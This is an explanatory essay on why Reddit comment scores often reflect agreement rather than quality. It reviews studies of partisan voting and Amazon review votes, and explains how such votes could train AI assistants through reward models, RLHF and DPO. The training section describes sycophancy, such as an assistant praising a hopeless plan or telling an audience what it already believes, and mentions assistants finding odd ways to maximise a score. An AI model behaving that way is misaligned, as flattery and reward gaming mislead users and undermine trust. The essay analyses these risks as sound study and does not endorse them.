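# Voting by agreement in online communities, and what it teaches AI assistants

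## How voting works on Reddit and how votes can train an assistant

Reddit is a discussion website divided into many thousands of communities. Its users post links, pictures and text, comment on one another's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Reddit turns each one's votes into a score and uses the scores to order what readers see.

Reddit votes now have a second use, which is training AI assistants. Developers need large numbers of human judgements about which of two replies is better, and these cost money to collect. Reddit comments already have scores, which look like a ready-made substitute. How good a substitute they are depends on why people vote. Voting by agreement means upvoting comments you agree with and downvoting those you disagree with, regardless of their quality. A score made up of such votes measures how popular an opinion is.

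### Subreddits, scores and karma

Each community on Reddit is called a subreddit and has a name that begins with "r/", such as r/politics for American political news or r/aww for cute animals. Magu, Mathan Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe how the site works in *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference*, a study of gun-policy forums. Users take part under pseudonyms, and every subreddit has its own moderators, who enforce local rules in addition to site-wide rules. Votes push well-rated posts and comments towards the top of the page, and the software can collapse a heavily downvoted comment so that readers have to click to open it. Magu and colleagues treat this as a soft form of removal, in which the comment stays on the page but fewer people will read it.

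People choose which subreddits to join, so most voters in a subreddit may share a position on its subject. That position is the community's prevailing view, and a comment that argues against it is a dissenting comment. Reddit does not poll voters on their opinions, so researchers usually have to infer the prevailing view.

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Richard Mills, in a working paper drawn from his thesis, examined how Reddit turned scores into rankings around 2012. The front-page formula used only a post's score and submission time. A post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes ranked level with a post of the same age that had ten upvotes and no downvotes, even though the first had divided its voters almost evenly. The formula also took the base-10 logarithm of the score, so a score of 100 counted for only twice as much as a score of 10, and a score of 1,000 for three times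 as much. This gave early voters a lot of influence.

Mills also obtained a complete record of one month's voting from Reddit's administrators. In March 2009 users submitted 352,902 posts and cast 3,446,522 votes, and 80% of those votes went to 7.8% of the posts. Nearly half of the posts (47.5%) had only the vote that Reddit adds automatically on submission. Mills suspected that many of the ignored posts in the largest subreddit had gone unseen. These figures are old and cover posts rather than comments, but in general a low score may mean either that readers disliked something or that hardly anyone saw it.

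Reddit "fuzzed" the upvote and downvote totals it displayed, adding noise so that people running automated voting programs could not tell whether their votes had counted. According to Mills, the difference between the two totals remained accurate, so a reader could trust a score of 10 without knowing whether it came from ten voters or 190.

Votes on a user's posts and comments also raise or lower the user's karma, Reddit's running measure of reputation, though Android Authority notes that one upvote does not translate into exactly one point. Communities have used karma to screen newcomers. According to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (August 2026), an article on a French technology site, Reddit now wants to rely less on karma and account age for this screening and more on its built-in systems against abuse, because the old barrier also kept out genuine new users.

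### What the etiquette asks for, and what voters do

Reddit has an informal code of conduct, the "reddiquette", which covers more than voting. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, mentions a rule against publishing other users' personal information. A guide to Reddit's customs on the technology site MakeUseOf advises readers to downvote only content that is low in quality, off topic or against the subreddit's rules, and not to downvote merely because they disagree. Mills found that Reddit's own help pages, as of November 2012, gave vague criteria, with upvotes for "good" content and downvotes for "junk". Under those criteria, someone who thinks an argument is badly wrong may well regard it as junk and downvote it in good faith.

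Nothing in Reddit's voting system checks a voter's reasons, and the available evidence suggests that people often don't follow the site's voting guidelines. Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, cited one study in which Reddit users rarely voted as the guidelines dictate, and another in which people interpreted the same reaction button differently depending on the site and the social setting. The button is the same for everyone, as they point out, but a community's habits shape what people use it for. Direct evidence about voters' motives is limited. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, studied how Reddit users talk about voting because, they wrote, very little was known about it.

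For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) surveyed 58 active members of twelve political subreddits about topics such as abortion rights, military spending and universal healthcare. For each topic, participants chose which of two opposing statements they agreed with, rated how strongly they agreed, and estimated whether most members of the subreddit agreed too. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to upvote someone else's comment expressing the same view. Across 439 responses, stronger agreement went with a higher stated likelihood of upvoting (a coefficient of 0.46 on the seven-point scale, p < 0.001).

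Perceived popularity may also affect upvoting. Participants said they would probably upvote 83.0% of the views that they shared and believed to be popular in the subreddit, against 65.4% of those that they shared but believed to be unpopular. If that gap is real, a dissenting comment loses some upvotes even from readers who privately agree with it. The evidence is weaker than for the result about strength of agreement, because the difference shrank to 0.22 points (p = 0.07) once Zhao and colleagues controlled for other factors, and they had not planned the analysis of upvoting in advance.

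A larger limitation here is that the survey asked about upvotes only for views that participants already held, and did not ask about downvotes, so we cannot tell from it how they would treat a good argument for the other side. A fair-minded voter who upvotes both views she shares and strong opposing arguments would give the same answers as a partisan.

Interviews give slightly better evidence of why people vote as they do. For *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion*, Eom, Hoang and Oei (2019) interviewed ten users and moderators of a subreddit meant for opinions that most people reject. One of them, a college student in Canada, usually upvoted opinions that he agreed with or liked. Another saw a basic conflict in using votes to select unpopular opinions, because people upvote a widely accepted opinion when they agree with it and think they are outside the mainstream. Interviews with ten volunteers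 from one forum can't establish how common voting by agreement is, but they show that it persists even in a community whose purpose conflicts with it.

It also matters who votes. In a questionnaire for *GuessTheKarma* (2018), an online game in which players judged pairs of Reddit images, 63.4% of respondents said they voted on posts, but only 12.9% said they did so on the page of new submissions, where posts begin. Most respondents called themselves heavy users, so the figures for ordinary visitors are probably lower. *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing and voting behaviour, found that about half of its participants voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. Only about 17% regularly (at least 80% of the time) looked at a post's content or comments before voting on it. Someone who votes on an article without opening it is judging its headline at best. Comments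 suffer less from this problem because their text is right next to the voting arrows.

Votes still have some value. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues also analysed 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits and found the most demagogic discussion, which oversimplifies issues and sets "us" against "them", in subreddits without voting. This is only an association, and it concerns the tone of discussion more than the fairness of scores, but it is some evidence that votes do more than measure popularity.

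### Many reasons, one number

A reader might upvote a comment because she agrees with it, it solved her problem, or it made her laugh. She might downvote it because it is false or rude, or because she dislikes its conclusion. Her vote doesn't record the reason, and the comment's score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, doesn't show how many people voted each way.

Collecting more votes does not solve the problem, because a larger crowd averages out individual whims but not a leaning that most of its members share. In a hypothetical community where 70 of every 100 voters hold the prevailing view and everybody votes by agreement, 100 votes would put a comment that restates that view at +40 (70 up, 30 down) and an equally careful dissenting comment at −40. With a thousand voters, the scores would be +400 and −400.

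The damage depends on how many people vote by agreement. Suppose half of the 100 voters do, while the other half upvote good comments and downvote bad ones, regardless of which side the comments take. A good dissenting comment then scores +30, because it loses a net 20 votes among the first half and gains 50 from the second. A bad comment that restates the prevailing view scores −30, and a good one scores +70. On these assumptions, the bad popular comment overtakes the good dissenting one once about 71 of the 100 vote by agreement. The real proportions are unknown and probably differ between subreddits.

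### From votes to a trained assistant

An AI assistant starts out as a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. At that stage it can write fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers train it further on examples of what people prefer.

This training usually uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two replies, and a label that marks one reply as preferred. The label often comes from a paid worker who has read both replies. On Reddit, a post can serve as the prompt and two of its comments as the replies, with the higher-scoring comment labeled as preferred.

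Developers can use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a model that reads a prompt and a reply and produces a number. In the standard approach the difference between two such numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

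In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the original model, because an assistant trained to maximise a score tends to find odd ways of getting a high one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs to train the assistant directly, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

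Either way, the label doesn't record why a comment won. Training rewards whatever sets the winning comments apart, whether they won by being accurate or by flattering the crowd. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues raise a similar worry about the recommendation systems that choose what social media users see, because these systems learn from likes and votes, which are an imperfect stand-in for users' preferences.

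Sycophancy, a well-known fault of assistants, is the tendency to affirm a user's beliefs or self-image at the expense of accuracy or candour. For example, a sycophantic assistant might praise a hopeless business plan because its author is plainly proud of it. Training on votes might seem to cause sycophancy: if votes reward agreement, then training on them would too, and the assistant would learn to agree with its user.

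This reasoning conflates the asker, who wrote the post, with the voters, the readers whose votes decide which reply counts as preferred. For example, someone in a frugal-living subreddit might ask whether to lease a new car, clearly hoping for a yes. One reply explains how a lease could suit him. Another tells him that leasing is a waste of money and that he should buy a used car with cash. The voters, who mostly believe this already, put the second reply well ahead. Training a model on that pair pushes it towards contradicting the asker and pleasing the voters.

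If votes reward agreement, a model trained on them could learn to repeat the opinions of particular communities to everyone, whether or not they want to hear them. It could learn to be blunt, if voters like seeing askers corrected. Or it could learn to infer from the prompt what its audience already believes and say that. This habit might carry over to private conversations with an assistant, where the asker is the only audience.

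## Who replies to whom, and whose comments score well, in political communities

People often call Reddit an echo chamber, where users mostly meet views like their own and have them reinforced. This description combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that conservatives and liberals in a political subreddit rarely talk to each other. The second is that a comment arguing against the prevailing view scores lower than it would if it argued for that view.

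In political communities, a comment can get many replies and still score badly. Members of a mostly liberal subreddit, for example, might answer every conservative comment at length and also downvote it. Scores matter more than replies to anyone who wants to train an assistant on Reddit votes. But researchers have mostly measured contact between the two sides, probably because anyone can see who replied to whom, while votes are anonymous.

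### Replies across party lines

De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, studied r/politics, the largest political subreddit, during the 2016 US presidential election. Reddit doesn't record anyone's party, so they inferred it from where else people posted. The subreddit r/The_Donald admitted only Trump supporters and removed users who dissented, while r/hillaryclinton and r/HillaryForAmerica supported Hillary Clinton's campaign. Of these three subreddits, they counted people who had posted only in r/The_Donald as Trump supporters, and people who had posted only in one or both of the others as Clinton supporters.

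That left 3,702 people (2.9%) who had posted on both sides. The researchers assigned each of them to the side where their comments had the higher average score. This tie-breaker assumes that people vote by agreement, but it affected too few people to matter much.

In 2016, 27,012 users labeled as Trump supporters and 4,206 labeled as Clinton supporters wrote something in r/politics. They replied to one another 716,765 times. Clinton supporters made up 13% of the group but wrote about 35% of the replies, and 72% of their replies went to Trump supporters.

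That 72% sounds dramatic, but Trump supporters were most of the group and received about two-thirds of all the replies, so people replying at random would often have landed on one. To work out how often, De Francisci Morales and his co-authors compared the real network with a random one. They kept the number of replies that each user sent and received, and reshuffled who replied to whom. In the random network, the chance that a given reply goes from a Clinton supporter (C) to a Trump supporter (T) is the product of two shares:

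P(C → T) = P(C writes it) × P(T receives it) ≈ 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.23.

The observed figure was 0.25. Clinton supporters sent 72% of their replies to Trump supporters, compared with the 66% expected by chance, and Trump supporters sent 38% of theirs to Clinton supporters, compared with an expected 34%. About half of all replies crossed party lines, compared with an expected 45%.

Clinton and Trump supporters therefore replied to each other only slightly more often than chance would produce in a forum both camps visited. After the researchers adjusted for differences in users' scores, the odds of a reply were 1.17 times as high between opponents as between allies, down from 1.20. Clinton supporters were also slightly less friendly when they answered Trump supporters than when they answered each other, averaging 0.011 and 0.058 respectively on an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1. Both averages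 are close to neutral, but the difference fits the idea that many of these exchanges were arguments.

A less noticed result of the same analysis is that, with party held constant, people were less likely to reply to each other the more they differed in the share of their comments that had positive scores (an odds ratio of about 0.5). Replies crossed party lines quite freely, but were less common between popular and unpopular commenters. De Francisci Morales and colleagues suggest that users may have been choosing not to reply to trolls.

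Later work on other forums found a similar pattern for party. *Evidence of Demographic rather than Ideological Segregation in News Discussion on Reddit* (Monti, Starnini and colleagues, 2023) examined r/news in each year from 2016 to 2020, with between 21,000 and 34,000 active users a year. The researchers estimated each user's leaning from the other subreddits where the user posted, then compared the leftmost quarter of users with the rightmost quarter. These groups replied to each other more than a random model predicted. Users did tend to reply to people of similar age and income, even though nobody on Reddit can see either directly, and this held after the researchers allowed for different groups' interest in different news topics.

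Whether a forum looks open or closed to the other side could also depend on which disagreement a researcher measures. *Navigating Multidimensional Ideologies with Reddit's Political Compass* (2024) covers two subreddits about the political compass, a chart with one axis for economic views and another for social ones. On the economic axis, left and right interacted about 10% more than chance in one subreddit and 15% more in the other. On the social axis, people instead interacted more with those who shared their position, up to 12% more than chance in the first subreddit and up to 18% more in the second.

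### Why other measures show more separation

Some well-known studies seem to conflict with these results because they measured different things. In *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020) compared Reddit with Facebook, Twitter and Gab, a platform that attracted the American far right. For Reddit, they inferred people's leanings from the news sites those people linked to, then averaged the leanings of the people each user interacted with. Facebook users discussing vaccines and Twitter users discussing abortion split into two camps, whose members were connected mostly to their own side. Users of r/politics formed a single group that leaned left, so Cinelli and colleagues concluded that Reddit had no clear-cut echo chambers.

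I would read little reassurance into that conclusion, and a reader should notice where it comes from.

Their definition of an echo chamber requires two opposed camps that keep apart, so a forum where nearly everyone leans the same way can't qualify. By that definition, Gab had no echo chambers either, because nearly everyone on it leaned right. Yet voting by agreement would hurt dissenting comments most in such one-sided forums.

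In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) used data on which communities people take part in to place Reddit's 10,006 most popular communities on a partisan scale. Their method puts communities close together when they share members. They found that political activity on Reddit became sharply more polarized around the 2016 election, and that people's earlier activity on the site did not account for the change.

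This is compatible with frequent replies across party lines. Someone can spend most evenings in r/The_Donald and still argue with opponents in r/politics. Waller and Anderson's method measures where people spend their time, while a count of replies in r/politics measures how often they engage with the other side there. De Francisci Morales and colleagues could label people's politics only because so many of them were regulars in partisan communities.

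Supporters of opposed political camps contribute to the same subreddits, but few of them engage directly on the same threads, according to *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019), as cited in Magu and colleagues' study of gun forums. The 2019 paper covers 39.8 million comments from four subreddits in 2016.

In *Online Political Debates*, D'Amico and Tabellini (2022) measured this separation in r/politics between June and November 2016. For each news story, they calculated Trump supporters' share of the comments by partisans. They then averaged that share across stories separately for each camp, giving more weight to stories on which the camp commented more. The average was 70.2% for Trump supporters and 46.2% for Clinton supporters, and the difference, 0.240, is their index of isolation. The index would be 0 if both camps spread their comments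 across stories in the same way, and 1 if they never commented on the same story.

The same calculation by news source gave an index of only 0.016. The two camps commented on articles from the same newspapers and websites, but chose different articles. Only half of the posts had comments from both camps. Some posts would lack one camp by chance, since the average post drew about seven comments from Trump supporters and five from Clinton supporters, and many drew fewer.

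Because the two camps tended to gather under different stories, people should have replied to their own side more often than a random reshuffle of the whole forum predicts. De Francisci Morales and colleagues instead found more replies between opponents than predicted, which suggests that opponents who met under the same story were especially inclined to answer each other. But these exchanges were a small part of the forum. Users posted 8.3 million comments to r/politics in five months of 2016, while the labelled partisans replied to one another fewer than 720,000 times in the whole year.

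### Who scored well in r/politics

De Francisci Morales and colleagues found that Clinton supporters' comments in r/politics had much higher average scores than Trump supporters' comments, even though Trump supporters outnumbered Clinton supporters by more than six to one in the sample. If only these two groups had voted, and had voted by agreement, Trump supporters' comments should have scored higher.

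They were far from the only voters. D'Amico and Tabellini used a stricter rule, counting users as supporters only if they made at least 95% of their partisan comments on one candidate's side. By their count, Trump supporters wrote 10.7% of the comments in r/politics and Clinton supporters 6.9%. Another 44% came from "independents", people who did nearly all their political commenting in forums with no declared side, and the researchers couldn't classify the rest. An independent may have strong opinions but never have joined a candidate's subreddit. If independents also cast most of the votes, and leaned left as Cinelli and colleagues' results suggest, Clinton supporters were a minority whose views voters broadly liked.

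In 2016 the forum's sidebar carried the instruction "Vote based on quality, not opinion", and the forum also asked readers to save downvotes for comments that were off topic or contributed nothing. There was still a large gap between the camps.

But the gap doesn't prove that people ignored the instruction, because Clinton supporters may have written better comments. They had more practice, since on average they replied far more often than Trump supporters did. Some Trump supporters may have come to provoke people, and others may have become careless or angry in a forum they considered hostile. De Francisci Morales and colleagues studied who talks to whom, and did not try to compare comments of equal quality.

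A later version of D'Amico and Tabellini's study, *Disengaging from Reality* (2024), gives better evidence because it follows the same people from one story to another. It covers 1,350 posts linking to Reuters articles and 97 "megathreads", which moderators open to gather discussion of a major event. The researchers marked by hand which of these carried bad news for a candidate, such as a scandal or a poor poll. They then compared partisans' scores under those posts with the same partisans' scores on other stories, and with the scores of independents commenting under the same post.

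Under the Reuters stories, partisans' comments scored about 4.2 points higher than expected when the news was bad for the opponent, a large bonus given that the average comment scored 5.4. When the news was bad for their own candidate, the average score of their comments hardly changed, but the chance that a comment got a positive score fell by 8 percentage points. In the megathreads, where the average comment scored 6.0, the bonus when the news was bad for the opponent was 4.6 points, and the penalty when it was bad for their own candidate was 3.0.

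The comparison holds the person constant, which rules out one camp having better writers as an explanation, but the comments themselves may differ. D'Amico and Tabellini found that partisans facing a scandal about their own candidate were more likely to bring up scandals about the opponent. A reader who downvotes "what about her emails?" under an article on something else may be enforcing the rule about staying on topic. The researchers also did not label what each comment argued, so a Trump supporter who criticised Trump over a scandal counts the same as one who defended him.

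The audience may change as well as the comments. Partisans were about 30% less likely than independents to comment on a Reuters story that was bad for their candidate, and about 30% more likely to comment on one that was bad for the opponent, after adjusting for how often each group commented on ordinary news. In October 2016, after a recording of Trump making lewd remarks about women was released, Trump supporters' share of comments in political forums fell by 7 percentage points within a day, from around 40%, while Clinton supporters' share rose by 6 points. For most of a week, partisans with bad news to avoid talked relatively more about topics such as baseball and finance.

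If voters avoid unwelcome stories as commenters do, the prevailing view may differ from one post to the next, even in the same subreddit. Nobody can check this directly from public data. D'Amico and Tabellini build it into a theoretical model in which people upvote only comments by users who share their politics. That assumption helps to explain why people might avoid unwelcome news, since they expect fewer upvotes there, but the model can't be evidence of voting by agreement because it assumes it.

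In tweets about the 2010 US congressional elections, approval followed party more closely than conversation did. An analysis of 250,000 tweets, cited by De Francisci Morales and colleagues, found that users mentioned people on their own side 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as chance would predict, but retweeted them 1.7 to 2.3 times as often. A mention can start an argument, whereas a retweet usually passes on something the user likes.

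### Users who also seek out disagreement

In *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, Efstratiou (2024) asked whether partisan communities give lower scores to members who also talk to the other side. He counted members as doing so if they had posted or commented at least once in r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

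Efstratiou studied four communities, ranging from the far-left r/ChapoTrapHouse, through r/SandersForPresident and r/Conservative, to the far-right r/The_Donald. The data include 48.2 million comments from July 2016 to December 2019. He assigned people to a home community if they made most of their comments there and had an overall score there above 1, the score every comment starts with. The second condition excluded people whom the community had consistently voted down, so the comparison left out the members most likely to suffer for dissent.

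He then paired each r/ChangeMyView participant with a similar non-participant from the same home community. He matched them on seven features: the date of their first comment and, for both the study period and the time before it, the number of comments, the share made in the home community, and the number of subreddits used. This rules out some obvious alternative explanations, such as participants being newcomers or commenting less. He did not match people on the quality or subject of their comments.

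| Home community | Mean score, participants | Mean score, non-participants | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 12.25 | 13.29 | 8.1% |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | 19.2% |
| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.5% |
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | 14.2% |

Participants scored lower in all four communities. The percentages are calculated relative to the midpoint between the two groups' scores. Relative to non-participants' scores, the largest gap is 17.5%. In r/Conservative, the gap was not statistically significant when comparing ranks (p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold) or raw means (far above it), but a comparison of log-transformed scores and a regression with further controls did find a difference.

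The effects were also very small. Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the spread within them, never exceeded 0.15, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Typical participants and non-participants had similar scores. In r/The_Donald, the medians were 3.9 for participants and 4.1 for non-participants. Most of the gap arose because non-participants wrote more of the highest-scoring comments. Efstratiou argues that this could still affect influence, since a comment with many votes gets more attention and then more votes.

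The study compares users rather than individual comments, so it doesn't show that partisans punish open-mindedness. A user who sometimes argues elsewhere may never write a dissenting comment in their own political community. A Sanders supporter who once debated cats and dogs in r/ChangeMyView counts as a participant. Efstratiou says the communities rewarded these people less rather than penalising them, and that he can't tell what caused the gap.

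His check on the participants' politics gives another reason for caution. He rated the news sites that people linked to from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), and in every community participants' links were less one-sided than non-participants'. In r/The_Donald, participants averaged −0.03 and non-participants 0.32, and the difference in r/Conservative was nearly as large. In r/SandersForPresident the averages were almost the same, at −0.73 and −0.78, yet it had the biggest gap in scores, and r/Conservative had the smallest. Four communities are too few to establish a pattern, but if heterodox views were driving the scores, one would expect the gaps in scores to match the political differences more closely.

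Style is another possible explanation. Partisan voters may prefer short, confident comments to longer, more careful ones, whichever side the comments support. Participants wrote more long comments, used language that readability formulas rate as harder, and sounded less confident. They were also less hostile in nine of twelve comparisons of insults, profanity and severe toxicity, so they should have scored higher than their peers if voters mainly rewarded civility.

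Efstratiou also tested whether downvotes drive people out of r/ChangeMyView, using 10.1 million comments that its users made across Reddit in 2018. He calculated how likely people were to move to another community after each sequence of votes. Whatever the votes, people nearly always made their next comment in the same community. In r/ChangeMyView, they were 0.4 percentage points more likely to stay after three downvotes in a row than after three upvotes.

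The evidence over longer periods is less clear. Among people active in r/ChangeMyView in the first half of the year, those who had left by autumn had 15% of their comments downvoted, compared with 11% for those who stayed. But most people in both groups had no downvoted comments, and Efstratiou treats the result as inconclusive. People also go to r/ChangeMyView expecting disagreement, so a dissenter in r/Conservative may not persist as they do.

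### Extreme comments and missing dissent

In strongly partisan communities, voters may reward forcefulness as well as agreement. Efstratiou cites Gaudette and colleagues (2021), who found in *Upvoting extremism* that the 1,000 most upvoted comments on r/The_Donald in 2017 contained substantially more extreme and hateful speech than less upvoted ones. Agreement alone would not produce that pattern, because mild pro-Trump comments also fit the crowd's views. Voters there seem to have preferred forceful versions of what they already believed. But r/The_Donald removed dissenters, so the study mostly compares supporters' comments with one another and reveals little about how voters would have treated a critic.

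Unlike most of the studies above, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2021) looked directly at dissenting comments. They studied people who eventually left a community devoted to QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and found, in Efstratiou's summary, that these people's dissenting comments began to receive lower net scores in the period before they left. The finding doesn't show whether other members lost patience with the doubters or the doubters became blunter as they lost their faith. A conspiracy community is also an extreme case, so r/politics may not work the same way.

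A milder example comes from r/AskHistorians, a subreddit for accurate answers to questions about history. Its moderators told Sarah Gilbert (2020) that visitors mostly upvote comments that look attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments get fewer votes. The moderators read many comments and know the subject, but they also have an interest in believing that visitors need moderators.

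Downvoted comments are less common on Reddit than one might expect if communities punish dissent. In Pew Research Center's *Seven-in-Ten Reddit Users Get News on the Site* (2016), 91% of all Reddit comments over three months had a positive score, and only 5% had a negative one. Among comments that named a presidential candidate, 11% were downvoted. The rate was also 11% in general political subreddits, but 3% in subreddits devoted to a single candidate.

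The low figure in candidates' subreddits has at least two possible explanations, as Pew Research Center points out. Nearly everyone there may have supported the candidate, or moderators may have removed critical comments and banned their authors before voters saw them. Neither would mean that voters tolerated dissent. A count of negative scores also misses most of the possible penalty for dissent. If a good dissenting comment earns 3 points when an equally good comment for the majority's side would earn 30, it has lost 27 points because of its conclusion, but it is still counted among the 91%.

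Some people who disagree never post their views. Zhao and colleagues designed their survey around the "spiral of silence", a theory by the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. It holds that people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is and discourages others who share it from speaking. The theory allows for a "hard core" who speak up anyway. If it holds on Reddit, the dissenting comments that researchers can find come disproportionately from unusually determined people, and the scores may partly reflect how such people write.

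### Labelling what each comment argues

Most of this evidence comes from the 2010s, and much of it from a single election campaign. Reddit banned r/The_Donald and r/ChapoTrapHouse in 2020. The research also concentrates on political and news forums, but people argue about politics in many other places, as *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) indicates. Different people read and vote on a comment about abortion in a parenting subreddit than on one in r/politics.

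The more basic gap is that these studies usually record who wrote a comment but not what it argued. Although language models have made it much cheaper to label the stance of many texts, studies from 2025 and 2026 only come close to filling this gap.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reports on Reddit posts about data centre construction. A classifier marked 246 posts as opposed, 96 as in favour and 456 as neither. Opposed posts scored much higher than favourable ones. In random pairings of the two, the share in which the opposed post scored higher exceeded the share in which it scored lower by 62 percentage points. Opposed posts also drew about 180 comments each, compared with about 54 for favourable posts.

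Opposed posts scored higher than favourable ones because more people voted on them. The upvote ratio, the share of a post's votes that are upvotes, did not differ significantly by stance. Higher scores for one side's posts therefore don't by themselves show that a crowd is rewarding its own opinion, since those posts may attract more voters. The stance labels apply only to posts, so they don't show how voters treated opposing comments underneath.

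Other researchers use votes to work out people's politics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) studied users of r/Conservative and r/democrats and excluded anyone whose comments had a negative average score, on the assumption that a community's support signals shared alignment. This is a sensible way to collect likely Republicans and Democrats, but the resulting data can't test whether partisans vote by agreement, because the selection assumes that they do.

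The clearest labels of commenters' positions come from outside politics. In r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong, and under the community's guidelines, commenters are supposed to state their verdict with a standard abbreviation. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025) uses these verdicts to identify each commenter's position. But the subreddit calculates its official verdict by adding up the upvotes on the comments that support each option. The winning side therefore has more upvotes in total by definition, so comparing the two sides' totals can't show whether voters rewarded agreement or were persuaded by better arguments. To find out, a researcher would need evidence of what voters believed other than their votes.

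## Tests that separate agreement from quality

In r/politics, Clinton supporters' comments scored higher than Trump supporters', and the difference could come from what voters believed or from how the two groups wrote. Similarly, any dissenting comment may score low because readers disagreed with it, because it was rude, or because its argument was bad. When possible causes vary together like this, comparing the outcomes doesn't show which one produced them. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

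Suppose that comments for the prevailing view average 30 votes and dissenting comments average 10. Independent judges rate the quality of the first group 6 out of 10 and the second group 5, and each extra point of quality adds 8 votes on either side. Quality then explains 8 votes of the 20-vote gap, and the other 12, or 60%, are the penalty for dissent. Researchers studying real communities rarely have the quality ratings, and they don't know how many votes a point of quality adds.

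The causes also affect one another. Someone who expects a hostile crowd may write defensively or lose their temper, so the prospect of downvotes can make a comment worse. It can also keep people from commenting at all. Magu and colleagues interviewed twenty Reddit users about gun politics and found that they hesitated to contradict a group's norms because they feared being downvoted and losing karma and their peers' approval.

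### The same review under two books

Amazon used to ask shoppers whether a product review was helpful, and displayed the result in a line such as "26 of 30 people found the following review helpful". The question is about usefulness, so a shopper who answers it as written should be willing to mark a review helpful even if she disagrees with it.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009), in *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, tested whether shoppers vote by agreement. They collected about four million reviews of some 675,000 books and analysed the million or so with at least ten helpfulness votes. They compared each review's star rating with the book's average. The further a review's rating was from the average, the smaller the share of voters who found it helpful, and even slight departures made a visible difference.

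Voting by agreement would produce this pattern, but so would conformity, the researchers' term for voters deferring to the consensus whatever they themselves think. The pattern could also appear if people with unusual opinions wrote worse reviews. On Amazon's US site, when two reviews were equally far from the average, the more positive one generally got better votes. This is the opposite of what the psychologist Teresa Amabile's work suggests, since she had found that people perceive negative reviewers as more intelligent than positive ones.

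To tell agreement from conformity, the researchers looked at books that divided readers. Even for these books, voters who defer to the consensus should prefer reviews near the average, while voters who reward agreement should prefer reviews near their own opinions, few of which are near the average. For example, if 60% of voters have opinions close to 4.4 stars and 40% close to 1.4, the average is 3.2, which is almost nobody's view.

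The researchers put this into a simple model:

h(x) = p · f(x) + (1 − p) · g(x).

Here p is the share of voters who are well disposed to the book, f and g are the distributions of opinion within the well-disposed and ill-disposed groups, and h(x) is how common an opinion of x stars is among all voters. Each voter calls a review helpful if its rating is close enough to her own opinion, so the share of helpful votes for an x-star review should follow h(x). The researchers proved that h has one peak when the two groups' opinions are close together, and two peaks with a dip between them when the opinions are far apart.

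The votes matched the model's predictions. Reviews with the average rating did best on books that people agreed about. As disagreement grew, reviews with ratings slightly above the average did best. On the most divisive books, both favourable and unfavourable reviews beat lukewarm ones. The British, German and Japanese sites showed the same patterns, except that in Japan unfavourable reviews of divisive products did better than favourable ones.

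These findings could still reflect writing quality, since a lukewarm review of a divisive book may be dull. The researchers could test this because copying was very common on Amazon. They found 8,313 pairs of reviews posted under different books in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical. In one pair, a self-described language instructor warned that a course that taught through songs would cause a splitting headache. The copies had different titles, and one said "Korean" where the other said "Chinese". Of the people who voted, 26 of 30 found the review of the Chinese course helpful, compared with 7 of 11 for the Korean course.

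If voters judged only the text, the two copies should do equally well. They did when averaged over all the pairs, but in many pairs both copies were about equally far from their own book's average rating. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by how far each copy was from that average, in steps of half a star. The copy nearer the average did significantly better in a large majority of these comparisons, and the more distant copy never did significantly better.

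This is strong evidence that something other than the writing affects votes. The size of the effect is unclear, because the researchers reported which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were. Identical text may also be less accurate in one place than in the other. If the Chinese course really causes headaches and the Korean one doesn't, a voter who knows this would be right to treat the two reviews differently. The researchers thought their results contradicted the idea that voters were responding to the products' real quality, but they left a direct test to later work.

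The study's analysis of divisive books separates agreement from conformity, but it doesn't control for the text of the reviews. The copied reviews provide that control, but there were too few of them to repeat the analysis.

A more obvious method is to ask independent people to grade the writing. Liu and colleagues (2007) did this for 4,909 reviews of digital cameras, using a precise definition of helpfulness based on thoroughness. The grades differed significantly from Amazon's votes, but Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues were rightly cautious about calling the difference bias. One review that mentioned an annoying delay between pictures was graded only "fair" because it covered few features, yet five of six shoppers found it helpful, which seems a reasonable view for someone choosing a camera. The graders also disagreed with each other about which category 12.5% of the reviews belonged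 in.

### When researchers know the rater's politics

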